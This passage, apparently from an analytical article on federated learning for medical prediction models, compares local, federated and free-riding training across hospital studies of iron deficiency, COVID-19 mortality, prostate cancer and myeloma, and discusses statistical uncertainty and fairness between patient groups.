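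The gains of 0.012 and 0.011 are probably real, at about 3.5 standard errors for AUMC and two for NHSBT, but the published ranges make them look more certain than they are. The 95% range for FedMAP at AUMC is 0.9590 to 0.9598. With about 1,600 iron-deficient test samples, the standard error of that AUC is about 0.0035, so the range should be roughly 17 times as wide. The range for local-only training, 0.9394 to 0.9545, has about the expected width, so the two ranges probably measure different things. Zhang and colleagues did no paired significance test.

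The methods rank differently on balanced accuracy, which depends on a cut-off, than on AUC. At NHSBT, every federated method had a higher balanced accuracy than local-only training, including FedAvg, which had a lower AUC. At AUMC, local-only training had the highest balanced accuracy. If the sites cared about the accuracy of their decisions rather than how well the model ranked patients, NHSBT would have had reason to join and AUMC to stay out.

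FedMAP also left the gap between the sites almost unchanged, at 0.091 with local-only training and 0.092 with FedMAP. Most of this gap probably comes from differences in who had a ferritin test, and no averaging method can make mild cases as easy to detect as severe ones. The labels also differ between the sites. Inflammation raises ferritin, so an iron-deficient hospital patient can have a level above 15 µg/L and be labelled healthy, and doctors often use a cut-off of 30 µg/L for that reason. AUMC's higher AUC therefore doesn't mean that its patients get better care from the model.

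### Five New York hospitals in 2021

*Federated Learning of Electronic Health Records to Improve Mortality Prediction* (Vaid, Jaladanki and colleagues, 2021) compared local-only, federated and pooled models at five Mount Sinai hospitals in New York City. The models predicted whether a patient with COVID-19 would die within seven days of admission. The table lists the hospitals by number of deaths and gives the AUCs in the order local-only / federated / pooled.

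| Hospital | Patients | Deaths | Median age | Women | Black | Hispanic | Logistic regression | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brooklyn | 611 | 148 | 72.5 | 45% | 53% | 3% | 0.791 / 0.793 / 0.816 | 0.822 / 0.829 / 0.823 |
| Queens | 540 | 124 | 68.1 | 36% | 12% | 37% | 0.706 / 0.694 / 0.734 | 0.791 / 0.809 / 0.783 |
| Mount Sinai Hospital | 1,644 | 118 | 63.3 | 42% | 24% | 28% | 0.693 / 0.772 / 0.791 | 0.750 / 0.786 / 0.792 |
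| Morningside | 749 | 93 | 69.8 | 45% | 36% | 35% | 0.660 / 0.767 / 0.789 | 0.747 / 0.791 / 0.751 |
| West | 485 | 27 | 66.3 | 47% | 23% | 23% | 0.482 / 0.801 / 0.829 | 0.719 / 0.836 / 0.842 |

The federated neural network beat the local-only one at all five hospitals, and the gain rose as the number of deaths fell: 0.007, 0.018, 0.036, 0.044 and 0.117. The number of patients doesn't explain this, because Mount Sinai Hospital has three times as many patients as Queens but slightly fewer deaths, and it gained twice as much. Regression to the mean doesn't explain it either, because the number of deaths was fixed before anyone trained a model.

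The gains depended on how many deaths a hospital had in its own data, not on its demographics. Brooklyn's patient mix differed most from the others', with the oldest patients and the largest share of Black patients, but the federated model did no worse there than Brooklyn's local model. Brooklyn gained little because its 148 deaths were enough for a reasonable local model. At West, a local model had about 19 deaths to learn from, and the logistic regression did no better than chance.

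The size of West's gain is uncertain. Vaid and colleagues give a 95% range of about ±0.006 for its federated neural network, but they averaged over 490 random divisions of the same patients, which doesn't reduce the uncertainty from having only 27 deaths. With so few deaths, the standard error is about 0.05.

### Training alone, taking part or free-riding

Local-only and federated training are not a hospital's only options. Kazlouski, Montoya Perez and colleagues (2025), in *Towards practical federated learning and evaluation for medical prediction models*, distinguish three:

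- **Training alone** on its own patients.
- **Taking part** in federated training.
- **Free-riding**, which means using a model that other hospitals trained, without contributing data.

One study compared how accurate a hospital's predictions are when it trains a model alone, takes part in federated training, or free-rides by using the shared model without contributing data. It used public prostate cancer data from hospitals in Europe, Asia and the United States. The models predicted whether a biopsy would find significant cancer from age, a blood test, prostate volume and an MRI score. To measure free-riding, the researchers trained a FedAvg model on all hospitals but one and tested it on the one left out. The average AUCs were almost the same, at 0.840 for training alone, 0.842 for taking part and 0.839 for free-riding.

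The results depended on hospital size, which the averages do not show. Training alone was clearly better than taking part at the three largest hospitals, which had between 774 and 1,640 patients. At the smallest, taking part was barely better than free-riding, because a hospital with 150 patients hardly changes a model trained on thousands. When Kazlouski and colleagues varied the number of local training patients, training alone became the best option at about 250. Taking part became noticeably better than free-riding at about the same point, so it was the best option at hardly any size. They conclude that a hospital should free-ride until it has enough patients and then train its own model.

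The threshold of 250 applies to a logistic regression with nine parameters. Larger models need more data, as Wang and colleagues found when FedAvg clearly beat local-only training for their intensive care networks. *Federated generative event models for tokenized electronic health records* (2026) describes much larger models that learn from intensive care records as sequences of events. A model trained at two institutions worked better at a third than local training did when the third had few records, but local training matched or overtook it as the records increased. The prostate cancer models followed the same pattern, but there local training caught up with less data. The New York results suggest counting patients with the outcome instead of all patients, because a hospital with 1,644 patients and 118 deaths was still short of data.

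A hospital can free-ride only if the other hospitals' patients are similar enough in the features the model uses, and demographics predict this poorly. *FedMann* (Sommers, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) linked the US Veterans Affairs (VA) health system, with 4,887 patients with multiple myeloma (a blood cancer), and Boston Medical Center, with 261. The VA's patients were 96% male and 60% non-Hispanic White, while Boston's were 59% male and 22% non-Hispanic White. The models predicted which patients would not receive the recommended first treatment. On Boston's test patients, Boston's own model had an AUC of 0.70, compared with 0.68 for both the VA's model and the federated one.

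Boston had only about 105 test patients, 25 of them without the recommended treatment, so the difference between its own model and the federated one could lie anywhere from 0.10 in favour of the federated model to 0.12 against it. This range is too wide to show whether one model is better or the two are equal. The federated model gave Boston more realistic risk estimates, while the hospital's own model predicted risks that were too low and too close together. But the VA had 95% of the weight in the average, so the VA's model alone might have done as well.

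The choice of whether to join matters most for hospitals with few patients, which are also the least able to test whether joining helps. By Emir and colleagues' figures, detecting a difference of 0.10 in AUC takes at least 36 test patients with the outcome, more than Boston had. A small hospital therefore has to rely on evidence from other hospitals of its size or on the number of outcomes in its training data.

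If each hospital does what is best for itself, with large ones training alone and small ones using the shared model without helping to train it, nobody trains the shared model. Kazlouski and colleagues suggest that a few large hospitals could maintain a shared model alongside their own and offer it to small hospitals free or for payment. This may also benefit the large hospitals, because a shared model gives them some protection if their patients change. On other hospitals' patients, locally trained models scored on average 4.1 points lower than the shared model.

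### What these comparisons leave out

None of these studies of donors, COVID-19, myeloma and prostate cancer reports accuracy by demographic group in its main article. The study of the 25 donation centres breaks its results down by region, and the others break theirs down only by site. Sommers and colleagues chose two health systems with very different patients but did not set out to test whether the model was fair to each group.

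A smaller accuracy gap between hospitals does not imply a smaller gap between patient groups. In a hypothetical case, half the patients at each of two hospitals are women. Trained alone, hospital A's model is right for 88% of men and 84% of women, or 86% overall, and hospital B's is right for 80% of men and 76% of women, or 78% overall. If a shared model is right for 94% of men and 80% of women at both hospitals, each has an overall accuracy of 87%. Both hospitals gain and the gap between them closes, but the gap between men and women grows from 4 points to 14, and accuracy for women at hospital A falls from 84% to 80%.

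A model for iron deficiency can raise its AUC among blood donors partly by recognising who is a woman, because the condition is much more common in women of childbearing age than in men. The iron deficiency study recorded sex at both sites, so AUC could be calculated separately for men and women without new data. NHSBT had about 1,700 iron-deficient test samples. Even if only a third of them came from men, the standard error of the AUC for men would be about 0.01.
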